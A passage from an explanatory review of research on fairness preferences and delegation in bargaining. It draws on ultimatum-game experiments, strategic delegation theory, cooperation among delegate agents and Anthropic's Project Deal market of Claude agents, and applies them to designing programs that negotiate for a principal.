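| People | 2,440 | 16 | 1 | 4 |
| Program maximising the product of both sides' gains | 2,400 | 14 | 2 | 5 |
| Program assuming self-interested responders | 2,100 | 13 | 8 | 0 |

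One game shows how the learned preferences helped. Without a deal, the proposer would score 75 and the responder 150. The program that assumed self-interest proposed 180 for itself and 155 for the responder, who refused although she would have gained 5. The program with learned preferences proposed 170 each, as the human proposer did, and the responder accepted, so the program scored 95 more than it would have without a deal.

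With only ten people in the test, the program's lead over human proposers was uncertain (p < 0.1), though its lead over the self-interest program was clearer (p < 0.05). The model also treated several choices by the same person as coming from different people. Responders believed that all the proposers were human, so the results don't show how they would have treated a proposer they knew was a program.

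A more basic limit for a principal who cares about fairness is that Gal and colleagues' program gave no weight to fairness itself. It learned what responders consider acceptable in order to earn more. A designer could use the same method to learn a principal's weights and have a program answer offers for her, but the researchers didn't test this. The designer would also need many choices from that one person, whereas the researchers pooled choices from 32 people.

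Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, collected far more choices per person and made fewer assumptions about the formula. In their main experiment, 73 students took turns choosing between two pairs of payoffs and predicting what another player would choose. The payoffs ranged from 1 to 5 points, which allowed 625 different pairs of options. Each student gave about 120 responses and had eight seconds for each.

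The researchers compared 476 utility functions using a score that improves with fit and worsens with extra parameters. The best function had seven parameters. Four were weights on the player's own payoff, the other's payoff, being behind and being ahead. The other three were exponents, which let the effect of a payoff or a gap grow faster or slower than its size. Removing the weight on the other's payoff worsened the score by about 442 points, and using a single weight for being behind and being ahead worsened it by about 233. The second-best function scored 17 points worse than the best, and the researchers treat a difference of 10 as decisive.

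The winner was the best of the functions compared, but it was still far from perfect. Its fit implies an average probability of about 69% (a geometric mean) for the response a student actually gave, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The best one-parameter function, which counts only the player's own payoff, reaches about 62%, so the other six parameters together add about seven percentage points.

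To check whether their method could recover known values, Stanley and colleagues also simulated 945 pairs of players and estimated how altruistic each simulated observer initially expected others to be. The estimates had a correlation of 0.755 with the true values. The researchers call this accurate, but the true values account for only about 57% of the variation in the estimates, even though the simulated players followed the model exactly.

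Their estimates for real people are harder to interpret. According to the paper's introduction, 27% of participants put a negative weight on the other's payoff, but according to its results, 51% of choosers do. The paper also gives three figures for how much more people value their own payoff than the other's: about three, seven and nine times. These figures can't all describe the same estimates, so a designer shouldn't use them as a starting point for modelling a principal's preferences.

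The experiment also differed from one-shot bargaining with money at stake. The students received course credit, not the points they won, and they could meet the same partner again. Someone who lowered a partner's payoff may have been punishing an earlier choice, but the model would classify this as spite because it uses only outcomes. The researchers compared the 476 functions by fitting them to the whole group, so the function that fits the group best may not fit each student best.

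In this experiment, a designer could not have learned students' preferences by asking what they thought other people would do. The correlation between the weight students gave to another's payoff and the weight they expected others to give was only 0.03. Blanco and colleagues found a sign that expectations can reflect preferences, since people who returned cooperation were also more likely to cooperate first, perhaps because they expected others to be like themselves. Until researchers know when people project their own preferences onto others, a designer needs the principal's own choices, including some where the rival explanations for her refusal predict different behavior.

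## How bargaining through a delegate changes fairness

People often behave differently when they bargain through a delegate, and so do the people who deal with the delegate. A designer who wants to know how fair her principal is may therefore get one answer by watching the principal divide money and respond to offers, and another by asking what the program should do on the principal's behalf.

### Handing the decision to another person

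Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, ran experiments with several rounds, in which principals either divided money with a recipient themselves or left the division to an agent they had hired. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. According to the summary in Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), *Shifting the Blame*, this happens because the principal feels less responsible for the result and the agent feels she is only carrying out orders.

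The effect may depend on who chooses to delegate. In *Self-selecting into being a dictator*, Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal (2020) let principals choose whether to hand over the decision. Those who kept it gave recipients less than the agents did, perhaps because the principals who most wanted the money kept the decision to make sure they got it. A designer therefore can't assume that someone who uses a delegate is trying to get away with giving less.

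Even a principal who never feels guilty could gain by delegating if other people blame the delegate instead of her. Bartling and Fischbacher tested this with groups of four students in Zurich. The first player could give everyone 5 points, or give himself and the second player 9 each and the other two 1 each. Or he could hand the choice to the second player, who then had to make it. Afterwards, one of the other two, drawn at random, could spend 1 point to take away up to 7 points from the other players. Each point was worth 3 Swiss francs, and in the main experiments the groups played only once.

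The receivers took away almost nothing after an equal split. After an unequal one, they took these amounts on average:

| Who chose the unequal split | Points taken from the first player | Points taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| First player | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| Second player, after the first delegated | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A die, after the first delegated | 2.98 | 0.68 |

When the second player chose an unequal split, receivers mostly punished him rather than the first player, although the first player could have prevented it. Delegating was therefore the most profitable choice. About 40% of second players given the decision chose the unequal split, so a first player who delegated could expect 0.4 × (9 − 1.31) + 0.6 × (5 − 0.24) = 5.93 points after punishment. He could expect 4.80 if he chose the equal split himself and 4.73 if he chose the unequal one. When receivers could punish,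 56% of first players delegated, compared with 17% when receivers could not.

The option to delegate also reduced how many people chose the equal split themselves. Under the threat of punishment, 63% of first players chose it when they had to decide themselves, but only 28% did when they could delegate. The share of groups that ended up with an unequal split was almost the same, at 38% and 39%. A designer who had only seen a principal choose without the option to delegate might think the principal cared about equality, when she mainly wanted to avoid blame.

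Fehr and Schmidt's formula can explain why receivers punish after an unequal split, but not whom they punish, because taking a point from either of the richer players reduces inequality by the same amount. Bartling and Fischbacher instead propose a measure of responsibility that assigns each player blame in proportion to how much he increased the probability of the unequal split.

Suppose receivers correctly expected the choices made in the experiment, where 17% of first players chose the unequal split, 56% delegated, and 40% of delegates chose the unequal split. Before anyone moves, the probability of an unequal split is 0.17 + 0.56 × 0.4 = 0.394. Delegating raises it by 0.006, to 0.4, and the delegate's choice of the unequal split raises it by another 0.6, to 1. By this measure, the first player's share of the blame is 0.006 ÷ 0.606, or about 1%, but he received about 25% of the two players'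 combined punishment. The measure predicts punishment better than measures based on inequality or reciprocity, but receivers seem to have also blamed the first player for giving up his chance to prevent the outcome.

A program that follows its principal's settings seems more like the die than like the second player. Receivers took more than twice as many points from a first player who had delegated to the die as from one who had delegated to a person. But they took fewer than the 4.64 points they took in the same experiment when the first player chose the unequal split himself. If people treat programs the same way, the principal will keep most but not all of the blame for what her program does.

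A program might take more of the blame if it appears to make choices. *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl, 2013) found that dictators could shift blame even to an intermediary who could choose only between two unfair options. The intermediary received more punishment than when the dictator chose directly, but not when she could only start a random draw. A language model that discusses a proposal at length may seem to be choosing even when its instructions rule out a fair offer.

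Using a delegate can also backfire. In *Shifting blame?*, Garofalo and Rott studied spokespersons who only announced what someone else had decided. When there was room for shifting blame, receivers punished both the decision maker and the spokesperson more for unfair decisions that the spokesperson announced. Garofalo and Rott attribute this to the way spokespersons delivered the message. The language model in the freight broker's program only words the offers, so it is closer to a spokesperson than to Bartling and Fischbacher's second player.

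### Instructing a program in advance

In *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018) studied programs that do exactly what their principals tell them to, unlike the delegates in Zurich, who made their own choices. In their first experiment, 197 people recruited online divided 20 lottery tickets in an ultimatum game and an impunity game. Some made their offers directly and others told a computer agent what to offer. Averaged over both games, people offered 7.22 tickets through an agent and 6.39 directly.

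In the second experiment, 198 people answered offers of only 2 or 3 tickets. Those who answered directly accepted 62% of the time, but those who had programmed an agent accepted only 39%. People with agents were more generous as proposers and stricter as responders. De Melo and colleagues interpret both as greater concern for fairness.

One proposed explanation for this change is that people decide differently when they program an agent. A responder who answers directly sees one offer, say 3 tickets, and decides whether to take it. A responder with an agent sees a list of every possible offer from 0 to 20 tickets and marks which ones it should accept. She has to think in general terms, before she knows what she will get, and comparing the offers encourages her to look for a consistent rule, which a social norm such as equal division provides.

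The third experiment tested this explanation by adding people who filled in the same list but had no agent. They accepted 46% of low offers, compared with 45% for people with agents and 60% for those who answered directly. Having an agent made no detectable difference, so deciding in advance apparently lowered acceptance. This also fits Oosterbeek and colleagues' finding that responders reject more offers in studies that ask them to state a threshold beforehand.

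The explanation works less well for proposers. Proposers with an agent chose a single offer, just as those without one did, and had no list of situations to compare. Neither group knew how the responder would react. The evidence for a difference is also weaker for proposers (p = 0.043) than for the responders in the second experiment (p < 0.001).

The researchers also changed their explanation of the proposers' generosity. In *Do As I Say, Not As I Do* (2016), de Melo, Marsella and Gratch attributed it to concern for social image, arguing that an agent is a lasting representation of its owner's values. In their later paper, they consider this unlikely because the participants were anonymous. The earlier paper reports 194 participants and almost the same averages as the later one, so the two probably describe the same experiment. The first should therefore not count as independent support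 for the second.

In the fourth experiment, 96 people played a seller of mobile phones in a longer negotiation over price, warranty and financing. The seller's best possible deal was worth 760 points, but the buyer followed a script and never offered more than 160. Of the people who instructed an agent, 23% reached a deal, compared with 44% of those who negotiated directly. Final demands averaged 484 points for people who used an agent and 307 for those who negotiated directly. People who reached no deal earned no lottery tickets.

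We can't easily tell from this experiment whether the people with agents were fairer or only more stubborn. They did not know what each deal was worth to the buyer, so they could not judge whether 484 points was a fair share. In the ultimatum game, by contrast, a responder who refuses 3 tickets out of 20 knows that she is turning down an unequal split.

Other researchers have found different results. De Melo and colleagues cite an experiment by Barbara Grosz and colleagues in which people demanded more through an agent. In another experiment they cite, by Avshalom Elmalech and colleagues, programmed decisions were closer to the predictions of game theory, which in an ultimatum game would mean accepting low offers. They also cite studies in which people programmed agents to act just as they themselves did.

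Delegation may also make people less honest. In 2025, Nils Köbis and colleagues reported in *Nature* that people cheated more when they delegated a task to a machine. They cheated more when the interface let them set a vague goal than when it required them to write explicit rules.

In de Melo's ultimatum games, people had to state explicitly what they wanted the program to do, by entering a number of tickets or marking each offer "accept" or "reject". They could not just tell it to get as much money as possible. Someone who sets a goal like that can benefit from a lie without asking for one, much as Hamman's principals could hire an agent without telling her to give nothing.

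This may explain part of the difference between the two sets of results, but the tasks also differ. People gain money by cheating and lose it by refusing a low offer, so delegation could make them more willing to do both. To separate the effect of the interface from that of the task, researchers would have to let people instruct an agent in both ways for the same ultimatum game.

### How people judge a machine's offers

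A principal might also choose different instructions if people judge her program by different standards than they would judge her. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, had 1,153 people in the United Kingdom rate each way a dictator could split £10, using Krupka and Weber's procedure. Some rated a human dictator, and the others rated a language model to which a person had delegated the decision.

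Both groups rated the equal split highest. But raters considered eight of the eleven splits less appropriate when a language model chose them, including every split that gave the recipient £5 or less. On the scale from −1 to 1, the rating was about 0.10 lower for giving nothing, 0.21 lower for giving £4 and 0.20 lower for giving £5.

Since an equal split is not selfish, its lower rating suggests that raters objected partly to the delegation itself. In Krupka and Weber's formula, the choice between two splits depends on the difference between their ratings, so lower ratings don't necessarily give a program a reason to be more generous. The rating for the equal split fell by about 0.1 more than the rating for keeping everything, so a program that used the new ratings would be slightly more likely to keep everything. The equal split's rating may have fallen more only because the rating for keeping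 everything was already low and could not fall much further.

In a second experiment, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it was to refuse offers in the ultimatum game. They rated refusing a generous offer, 6 or more out of 10, as more appropriate when it came from a language model than when it came from a person, by 0.12 to 0.17. They did not rate refusing a low offer as more appropriate when it came from a model. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people think a model should not give away too much of the money of the person it represents.

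When the language model was the responder, raters did not judge its refusals differently from a person's. People may therefore disapprove less of a program that refuses low offers for its principal than of one that divides money for her. But the raters were judging appropriateness, and people may behave differently when their own money is at stake.

### How people respond with money at stake

Experiments have produced mixed results on how responders react to low offers from machines. In 2003, Alan Sanfey and colleagues found that people accepted unfair offers from computers more often than from other people. De Melo and colleagues found no difference in their second experiment, where responders accepted 52% of low offers from agents that represented someone and 50% of those from people. According to Niszczota and Antoniou, Fabian Dvorak and colleagues found in 2025 that responders raised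 the minimum offer they would accept when a language model made the offer.

The results may differ because responders had different beliefs about the machine. De Melo and colleagues point out that Sanfey's participants may have thought the computer was making offers at random, and people are more forgiving of an unfair offer that nobody intended. It may also matter who receives the machine's earnings.

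In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), participants played a bargaining game with up to three rounds of offers, against either another person or an agent based on GPT. When the agent's earnings went to nobody, responders accepted its unfair offers about as often as a person's. They were significantly more willing to accept when its earnings might go to another participant.

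This result may not apply to a principal who has programmed her own agent. A responder who refuses the GPT agent's offer may hurt someone who had no part in choosing the offer. A responder who wants to punish unkind conduct has more reason to refuse if the principal chose the offer herself.

Findings are more consistent on how much people offer to machines. In Fu and colleagues' study, proposers offered less to the agent than to people, and did not offer it significantly more when a person might benefit from its earnings. In de Melo's first experiment, people offered an average of 7.27 out of 20 tickets to other people and 6.34 to agents that represented someone.

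*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments with real bargaining. It analyses the choices of 2,234 people, who played in groups of three. Each group had 12 points to divide, and any two players could agree on a split that left the third with nothing. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but all the players were people. None knew their own label, so the label could not have lowered players' earnings by changing how they saw themselves.

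In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned £0.73 per round, about 18% less than the £0.88 that players labelled Human earned. Players labelled AI were left out of agreements slightly more often, but most of the gap came from the smaller shares they received when they were included. When a player labelled Human faced one opponent with each label, she first offered the other Human 3.33 points on average and the AI 2.39.

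Godazgar and colleagues told some groups that the AI was acting on a person's behalf and others that it was acting independently. They expected the first description to reduce the disadvantage, but found little evidence that it did. The gap was £0.148 when the AI represented a person and £0.160 when it did not, though the data do not rule out a modest effect. The same three players also stayed together for ten rounds, so some of their choices may have been attempts to influence later ones. Still, a principal should not count on people treating her program as they would treat her just because they know it represents her.

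### Direct choices or instructions

If the principal's instructions differ from what she does in person, the designer has to decide which to use. Suppose she accepts as little as 25 out of 100 when she bargains herself but tells her program to refuse anything below 35. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, the first threshold corresponds to an α of 0.5 and the second to about 1.17. A designer who combines the two might end up with a threshold of 30, which matches neither what the principal does nor what she asked for.

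The program has good reason to follow the principal's instructions. They state what she is authorising it to do, and she gives them when she has time to compare offers. She may accept 25 in person only because she finds it hard to turn down money in front of her. If she has thought about this and still wants the program to refuse, it should not copy what she regards as a weakness.

But she may also have set the threshold without thinking enough about what it would cost her. De Melo's responders accepted 62% of low offers when they answered directly and 39% when they answered through agents. If the direct answers better reflected what they wanted, the agents refused many offers that their principals would have wanted to accept. The acceptance rates don't show which answers people would keep after seeing both.

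The designer can find out whether the principal stands by her instructions by showing her a particular offer, such as 30, that she would have accepted herself but the program will refuse. As with refusals that may be only habits, the program should follow her instructions if she still wants to refuse once she knows what she would give up. Her direct choices can help the designer find instructions she may want to reconsider, but they do not override those instructions.

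A program can follow its principal's view of fairness only if her instructions are explicit. Someone who gives away 30 out of 100 in a dictator game may tell her program to "get the best deal" without meaning that it should keep all 100. The designer should not treat that instruction as evidence that the principal no longer cares about fairness. The designer should ask her how much the program may keep when the other side has no say, and whether it may lie to get more. If, to gain bargaining power, the principal wants a program that is tougher than she is, she should say so.

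The designer also needs to tell the principal how people are likely to treat the program. De Melo's proposers offered agents about 5 less out of 100 than they offered people. Suppose the principal sets a threshold of 30, and a seller who would have offered her 32 in person offers her program 27. The program rejects the offer and both sides get nothing, although she would have accepted 32. Once she knows this, she may lower the threshold to save the deal, or keep it because she thinks a person who bargains through a program deserves the same offer as anyone else.

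## Why a principal may want a delegate unlike herself

A principal may do better with a program whose α differs from her own, even if the designer knows her α exactly and she stands by it, because the other side's offer can depend on what her program will accept. Economists call it strategic delegation when someone gives a delegate aims different from her own in order to change what the other side does.

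The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1956 that a bargainer can gain by giving up some of her choices. If she can no longer accept less than 40, the other side must offer at least 40 or go without a deal. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of a player who commits to a strategy by giving an agent irreversible instructions to follow it.

### A delegate more envious than its principal

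Suppose the principal is the responder in an ultimatum game over 100 and has an α of 0.5. The proposer wants only money and can see her program's α, so he offers the least the program will accept, which is α/(1 + 2α) of the total.

| Program's α | Offer | What the offer is worth to the principal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 − 0.5 × 100 = −50 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 25 − 0.5 × 50 = 0 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 − 0.5 × 20 = 30 |
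| 10 | 47.6 | 47.6 − 0.5 × 4.8 = 45.2 |

A program that copies the principal's preferences gets her a deal that is no better for her than refusing. If she overstates her envy and gives the program an α of 10, she gets a deal worth about 45. The program really would refuse an offer of 40, which she would gladly accept herself, but she loses nothing as long as the proposer knows this and offers enough for the program to accept.

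Overstating α cannot get her more than half, but setting a floor on the offers her program accepts can. If the floor is 80, a selfish proposer offers 80. With a β of 0.25, she values this at 80 − 0.25 × 60 = 65, compared with 50 for an even split. With a β above 1/2, she would prefer the even split. A high floor is also riskier if the proposer dislikes inequality too. A proposer with an α of 1 would rather have no deal than keep less than a third, so he would not offer 80.

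### When both sides bind their delegates

Suppose the proposer's principal has bound his program to offer at most 30. If the responder's program has an α of 10, it refuses anything below 47.6, so both sides get nothing. Accepting 30 would have been worth 30 − 0.5 × 40 = 10 to the responder's principal, and the proposer's principal would have kept 70.

The result depends on what each side knows when it chooses. If the responder's principal learns of the limit before she chooses her program, her best choice is one with an α of 0.75, which accepts 30. If she has already chosen and the proposer's program can see her program's α, the limit can only prevent deals, because the proposer's program would offer the least that hers accepts even without the limit.

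She is gambling if she has to choose α without knowing whether there is a limit. An α of 10 gets her 45.2 if there is no limit and 0 if there is, while an α of 0.75 gets her 10 either way. The higher α is the better bet unless she thinks the chance of a limit is above about 78%, so she can choose sensibly and still end up without a deal.

Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000) note in *Bargaining Through Agents* that face-to-face bargaining is very efficient in the laboratory but often breaks down in the real world. They argue that this is because the people who meet in real negotiations are usually agents, not principals. De Melo and colleagues' phone sellers fit this account, since they reached fewer deals when they instructed an agent.

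The power to make binding commitments does not always lead to breakdown, however. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had 288 people in Jena bargain over 12 euros for 16 rounds, with a new partner each round. If a pair failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder nothing. Some pairs played an ordinary ultimatum game. In a second version, the responder could first announce a minimum she could not lower afterwards. In a third, both players could do this at the same time.

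If both players care only about money, the responder should demand 10, leaving the proposer with the 2 he would get anyway. No responder demanded 10; the average demand was about 6.4, and most asked for roughly half. These demands were well above the minimums responders set in the ordinary game, where the proposer could not see the minimum. Responders evidently understood that a visible commitment could raise the offer, but they rarely used it to get much more than an equal share.

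Responders who could commit faced the same incentives as ordinary proposers but demanded significantly less, so fear of refusal alone does not easily explain their restraint. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunities fit the results best. A responder who makes a moderate demand leaves the proposer with good options, and the proposer may return the kindness.

When both players could commit, proposers often committed to an even split too, although they had nothing to gain by it. In the later rounds, almost all pairs that could commit reached a deal, while pairs in the ordinary game kept losing money through refusals. Commitments caused little trouble here because both sides mostly chose compatible limits near half. The example with limits of 30 and 47.6 fails because the proposer's side insists on more than half. The participants set their own limits, and they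 might have been less restrained if a delegate had done so for them.

### Instructions the other side cannot see

If the proposer cannot see the program's α, he will make the same offer whatever program the principal chooses. If he offers 30, a program with an α of 10 refuses a deal worth 10 to her, while a copy of herself accepts it. The copy does at least as well as any other program against every possible offer. If the proposer knows her true α, he can work out that a copy is her best choice and offer 25.

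The same problem arises if she can secretly alter the instructions. Suppose she shows him a program with an α of 10 but can replace it before his offer arrives. If he offers 30, she would want a program that accepts, so he has no reason to believe he will face the one he saw.

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, found that a contract between a principal and an agent cannot change the equilibrium outcomes if the other side cannot see it and two conditions hold. The principal and the agent must have the same preferences over income and effort, and everyone must know that some contract solves the usual problems of getting an agent to act in the principal's interest. When these conditions fail, as they typically do, terms that the principal included only to motivate the agent or share risk can also commit her in her dealings with others, even though they cannot see the contract.

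A seller might pay her broker a bonus only for prices above 150 so that he works harder. The bonus also makes him reluctant to settle for 140. If a buyer knows that brokers usually have such contracts, he may offer more without seeing this broker's contract. A program needs no bonus to make it work hard, so its owner cannot rely on buyers to assume it has one. She has to show the other side which program she is using and convince them that she cannot change it.

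Other markets provide evidence that visibility matters. In a 2001 experiment by Stephen Martin, Hans-Theo Normann and Christopher Snyder, a monopoly supplier made offers to two competing firms. The supplier could earn most by limiting how much both firms sold, but after making a deal with one, it could gain by selling more to the other. According to Moellers, Normann and Snyder, total profits averaged two-thirds of the maximum when the offers were secret. When the contracts were public, the supplier regularly kept the market monopolised.

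Delegates can also affect offers in ultimatum games without committing the proposer to anything. In *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) found that proposers kept a larger share when they used such a delegate, whether they had to use one or chose to. One possible reason is that responders blame the delegate for a low offer, as they did in Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment.

Chlaß and Miettinen report that responders benefited from a delegate when the proposer could see the delegate's incentives. But Fershtman and Gneezy found that delegation reduced the responder's share when the proposer could not observe it, because proposers thought the delegate would be more willing to accept a tough offer. Delegation the other side cannot see can therefore leave a principal worse off than having no delegate. If her program has a secret threshold of 40, she may receive lower offers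 than she would in person, and the program will then refuse them.

She could tell the other side about the threshold, but they would need a reason to believe her. *Lying about Delegation* studies an ultimatum game in which a proposer who chose the offer himself can claim that a third party chose it, and the responder cannot check. A principal could likewise claim that her program's threshold is fixed when she can still change it.

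Even when the other side can see the instructions, it may not respond as expected. In *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000), the owners of two competing firms chose whether to pay their managers for profit alone or add a bonus for sales. In theory, both owners should add the bonus, because it leads a manager to sell more and the rival's manager to respond by selling less. In the experiment, they rarely did, which was reasonable because managers with different contracts did not behave as the theory predicted. A principal should likewise give her program an exaggerated α only if she expects the other side to respond with a better offer.

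### How unseen toughness could evolve

People cannot show strangers their preferences either. If toughness raises earnings only when others can see it, why do so many people refuse low offers in anonymous games? Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed an evolutionary approach to such questions in 1992. In their model, people act rationally on their preferences, and the preferences of those who earn the most money spread. A person's preferences are then somewhat like a delegate, since they determine which offers she refuses, but their survival depends only on her earnings.

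Güth and Yaari assumed that players could recognise each other's preferences, which is like assuming that a proposer can see a program's α. *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations* (Huck and Oechssler, 1998) drops this assumption. Its proposers know how many people in the group would refuse an unfair offer, but not which ones.

To illustrate their model, suppose a proposer dividing 100 can offer either 50 or 5. Some players accept either offer, while others enjoy revenge and refuse 5. Everyone plays everyone else in the group twice, once as proposer and once as responder. At first, too few players refuse 5 to make offering 50 worthwhile, so everyone offers 5.

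In a group of ten, a refuser gives up 5 in each of her nine games as responder, or 45 in total. As proposer, she earns 95 more than an accepter does, because she never makes an offer to herself and so meets one more person who accepts. She finishes 50 ahead of the accepters, so refusers become more common. In a group of 30, she would give up 145 as responder and fall behind. Refusers do better whenever the group has fewer than 100 ÷ 5 = 20 members.

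Once roughly half the group would refuse an unfair offer, proposers earn more by offering 50, and refusers no longer give anything up. Huck and Oechssler extend the result to large populations made up of small groups that split when they grow too big. If the groups stay below a critical size and mutations are very rare, almost everyone makes fair offers in the long run. They do so only because they fear refusal, since nobody in the model cares about treating others fairly.

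A player who refuses 5 in all nine games gives up 45 and makes each of the other nine players 95 poorer. Her preferences spread because she earns more than the others. That is no reason for a principal to want a tougher program if she wants money and does not care about finishing ahead of anyone.

The result also depends on which games people play. Berninghaus, Korth and Napel (2007), in *Reciprocity*, studied players who must bring the same social preferences to both ultimatum and dictator games. The players evolved a strong preference for reciprocity but little interest in equality for its own sake. Güth and Napel (2006), in *Inequality Aversion in a Variety of Games*, also concluded that the mix of games affects which preferences are stable. A principal who gives one program the same α and β for every negotiation has a similar problem, because the values that earn the most in one role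 may cost her money in another.

### Objectives that refer to each other

A principal may also want a delegate that is more considerate than a pure money-maximiser. A designer could then have each program count the other principal's satisfaction as well as its own principal's money. But if the other principal's satisfaction depends on the first's, neither can be calculated alone. Write x_A and x_B for the two principals' money and S_A and S_B for their satisfaction:

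S_A = x_A + a × S_B

S_B = x_B + b × S_A

Substituting the second equation into the first gives S_A = (x_A + a·x_B) ÷ (1 − ab). The equations have exactly one solution whenever ab is not 1. If A gets 60, B gets 40 and both weights are 0.5, S_A is 80 ÷ 0.75 = 106.7 and S_B is 70 ÷ 0.75 = 93.3. The two values add up to 200, although A and B divided only 100.

If both weights are 1, S_A must equal 60 + S_B and S_B must equal 40 + S_A. This makes S_A equal to 100 + S_A, which is impossible. If both weights are 2, the equations have a solution, but it makes little sense. S_A is then 140 ÷ (1 − 4) = −46.7, and giving both principals more money lowers it further. If two programs tried to find this solution by taking turns updating their numbers, the numbers would grow without limit. A designer who uses positive weights should therefore keep their product below 1.

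A solution does not prevent double counting. S_A already includes A's concern for B, so a program that maximises S_A maximises x_A + 0.5x_B. If the designer overlooks this and adds 0.5 × S_B to make the program considerate, the weight on B's money relative to A's rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Suppose a concession would cost A 10 and give B 15. A would refuse to make it, because 15 × 0.5 is only 7.5, but the program would agree, because 15 × 0.8 is 12.

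The designer can avoid both problems by counting the other side's money instead of its satisfaction, as Fehr and Schmidt's formula does. The program then needs no estimate of how much B cares about A.

A delegate's instructions can also refer directly to the other delegate's instructions. *Observable Strategies, Commitments, and Contracts* discusses the idea that two players could cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if each could see the other's strategy, or send a delegate whose instructions the other could see. Each would cooperate only with someone who followed the same conditional strategy. But if both delegates are told to "cooperate if the other cooperates, otherwise defect", they follow that instruction whether both cooperate or both defect, so the designer still has to give them some way to settle on cooperation.

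### Faithful agents and cooperative agents

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies the general case, in which several principals each hand all their decisions to an agent. It distinguishes control, where an agent acts as its own principal would want, from cooperation, where the agents work well together. Either can fail because the agents have the wrong preferences or are not capable enough.

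Their main example has two self-driving cars, each of which can take the autobahn or a road along the beach. A car scores 6 for the autobahn and 2 for the beach road, but if both choose the same route, congestion lowers each car's score by 3 on the autobahn or 2 on the beach road. Suppose the passengers value the routes as their cars do. A car then does better on the autobahn whichever route the other takes, scoring 3 rather than 2 if the other takes the autobahn and 6 rather than 0 if the other takes the beach road. So two cars that faithfully serve their passengers both take the autobahn and score 3 each, although they would average 4 if they took different routes.

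The loss can be much larger in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two negotiating programs earn their principals 98 each if both are soft and 1 each if both are tough. If only one is tough, its principal gets 100 and the other gets nothing. Programs that faithfully pursue their principals' interests will both be tough, leaving each principal with 1. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in such games the loss can come arbitrarily close to the full difference between the best and worst possible results, even when every agent has its principal's exact preferences and makes no mistakes.

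Agents that are both faithful and fully cooperative guarantee an outcome in which no principal could gain without another losing. They may not achieve the principals' highest total, because an agent can rank every deal as its principal does and still use a different scale. Suppose one deal gives A 30 and B 60, while another gives A 50 and B 20. Agents that maximise the total choose the first, with 90 against 70. If the designer of A's agent triples all of A's scores, the totals become 150 and 170, so the agents choose the second. A's agent still ranks all the deals as A does, but A has gained 20 and B has lost 40. Cooperative agents therefore also give principals a reason to exaggerate how much a deal matters to them.

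Sourbut and colleagues also derive a limit on how far the principals' average result can fall below the best possible one. The limit rises as agents become less faithful, make more mistakes or cooperate less well, and it also depends on whether they use comparable scales. In simulations of randomly generated games, the principals did better as each of the four qualities improved. In games with only about ten possible outcomes, where coordination was easy, having the right preferences mattered more than being capable. Random games are a poor guide to how much each quality matters in actual negotiations, which have more structure.

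These results take the agents as given and do not focus on how principals respond to each other's choice of agent. By this measure of control, a program with an α of 10 is less faithful to the responder than one with her own α of 0.5. She chooses it because a selfish proposer who can see the program's α offers 47.6 to the first and only 25 to the second.

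## Language models as delegates

A principal who has never heard of α can still tell a language model what she wants. She might write "don't take an insulting offer, but don't squeeze anyone who is hard up", and the model will produce bids and replies that seem to follow from this. Such instructions can replace the formula only if they change the terms of the deals as well as the tone of the messages, and if the model behaves acceptably in the many situations they don't cover.

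### Instructions in a market of colleagues

*Project Deal* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested such instructions with real goods. For a week in December 2025, the company let 69 of its employees trade their belongings through Claude agents. Each employee had $100 to spend and first talked to Claude for less than ten minutes about what to buy and sell, at what prices, and how the agent should negotiate. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total.

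One participant asked his agent to be "nice and not a haggler" because the others were his coworkers. Another wanted his to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Aggressive instructions made no statistically significant difference to the results. Sellers who gave them got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. When Anthropic adjusted for asking price, the difference shrank to around $1 (p = 0.275). Buyers who gave aggressive instructions paid $0.56 more, which was also not a significant difference (p = 0.778).

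The choice of model did affect prices. Anthropic ran the market four times but carried out the trades from only one run, in which every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then its most advanced model. In two of the other runs, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead of Opus. The average price was about $20. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as seller and paid $2.45 less as buyer. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

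These results don't show that instructions have no effect. The p-value for aggressive buyers implies a 95% range from about $3.30 less to about $4.50 more, so they may have saved as much as buyers did by having Opus. The estimated increases in the chance of selling an item are also close, at about 5 percentage points with aggressive instructions and 7 with Opus, though neither is statistically significant. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but participants chose their own instructions, so the hard bargainers may have differed from the rest in other ways. Anthropic also cites a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra in which people's prompting strategies affected how well their agents performed.

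The agents followed instructions about tone closely. One participant asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy, and got one. In an all-Opus run, the cowboy answered an asking price of about $75 for the folding bike with an offer of $55, and the seller's agent proposed splitting the difference at $65. Although this looks fair, the price depends on where each side starts. If the seller's agent had asked for $95 and the buyer's offer had stayed at $55, the midpoint would have been $75. A principal may have no way to check whether her agent's prices are fair, even though she can easily check whether it sounds fair.

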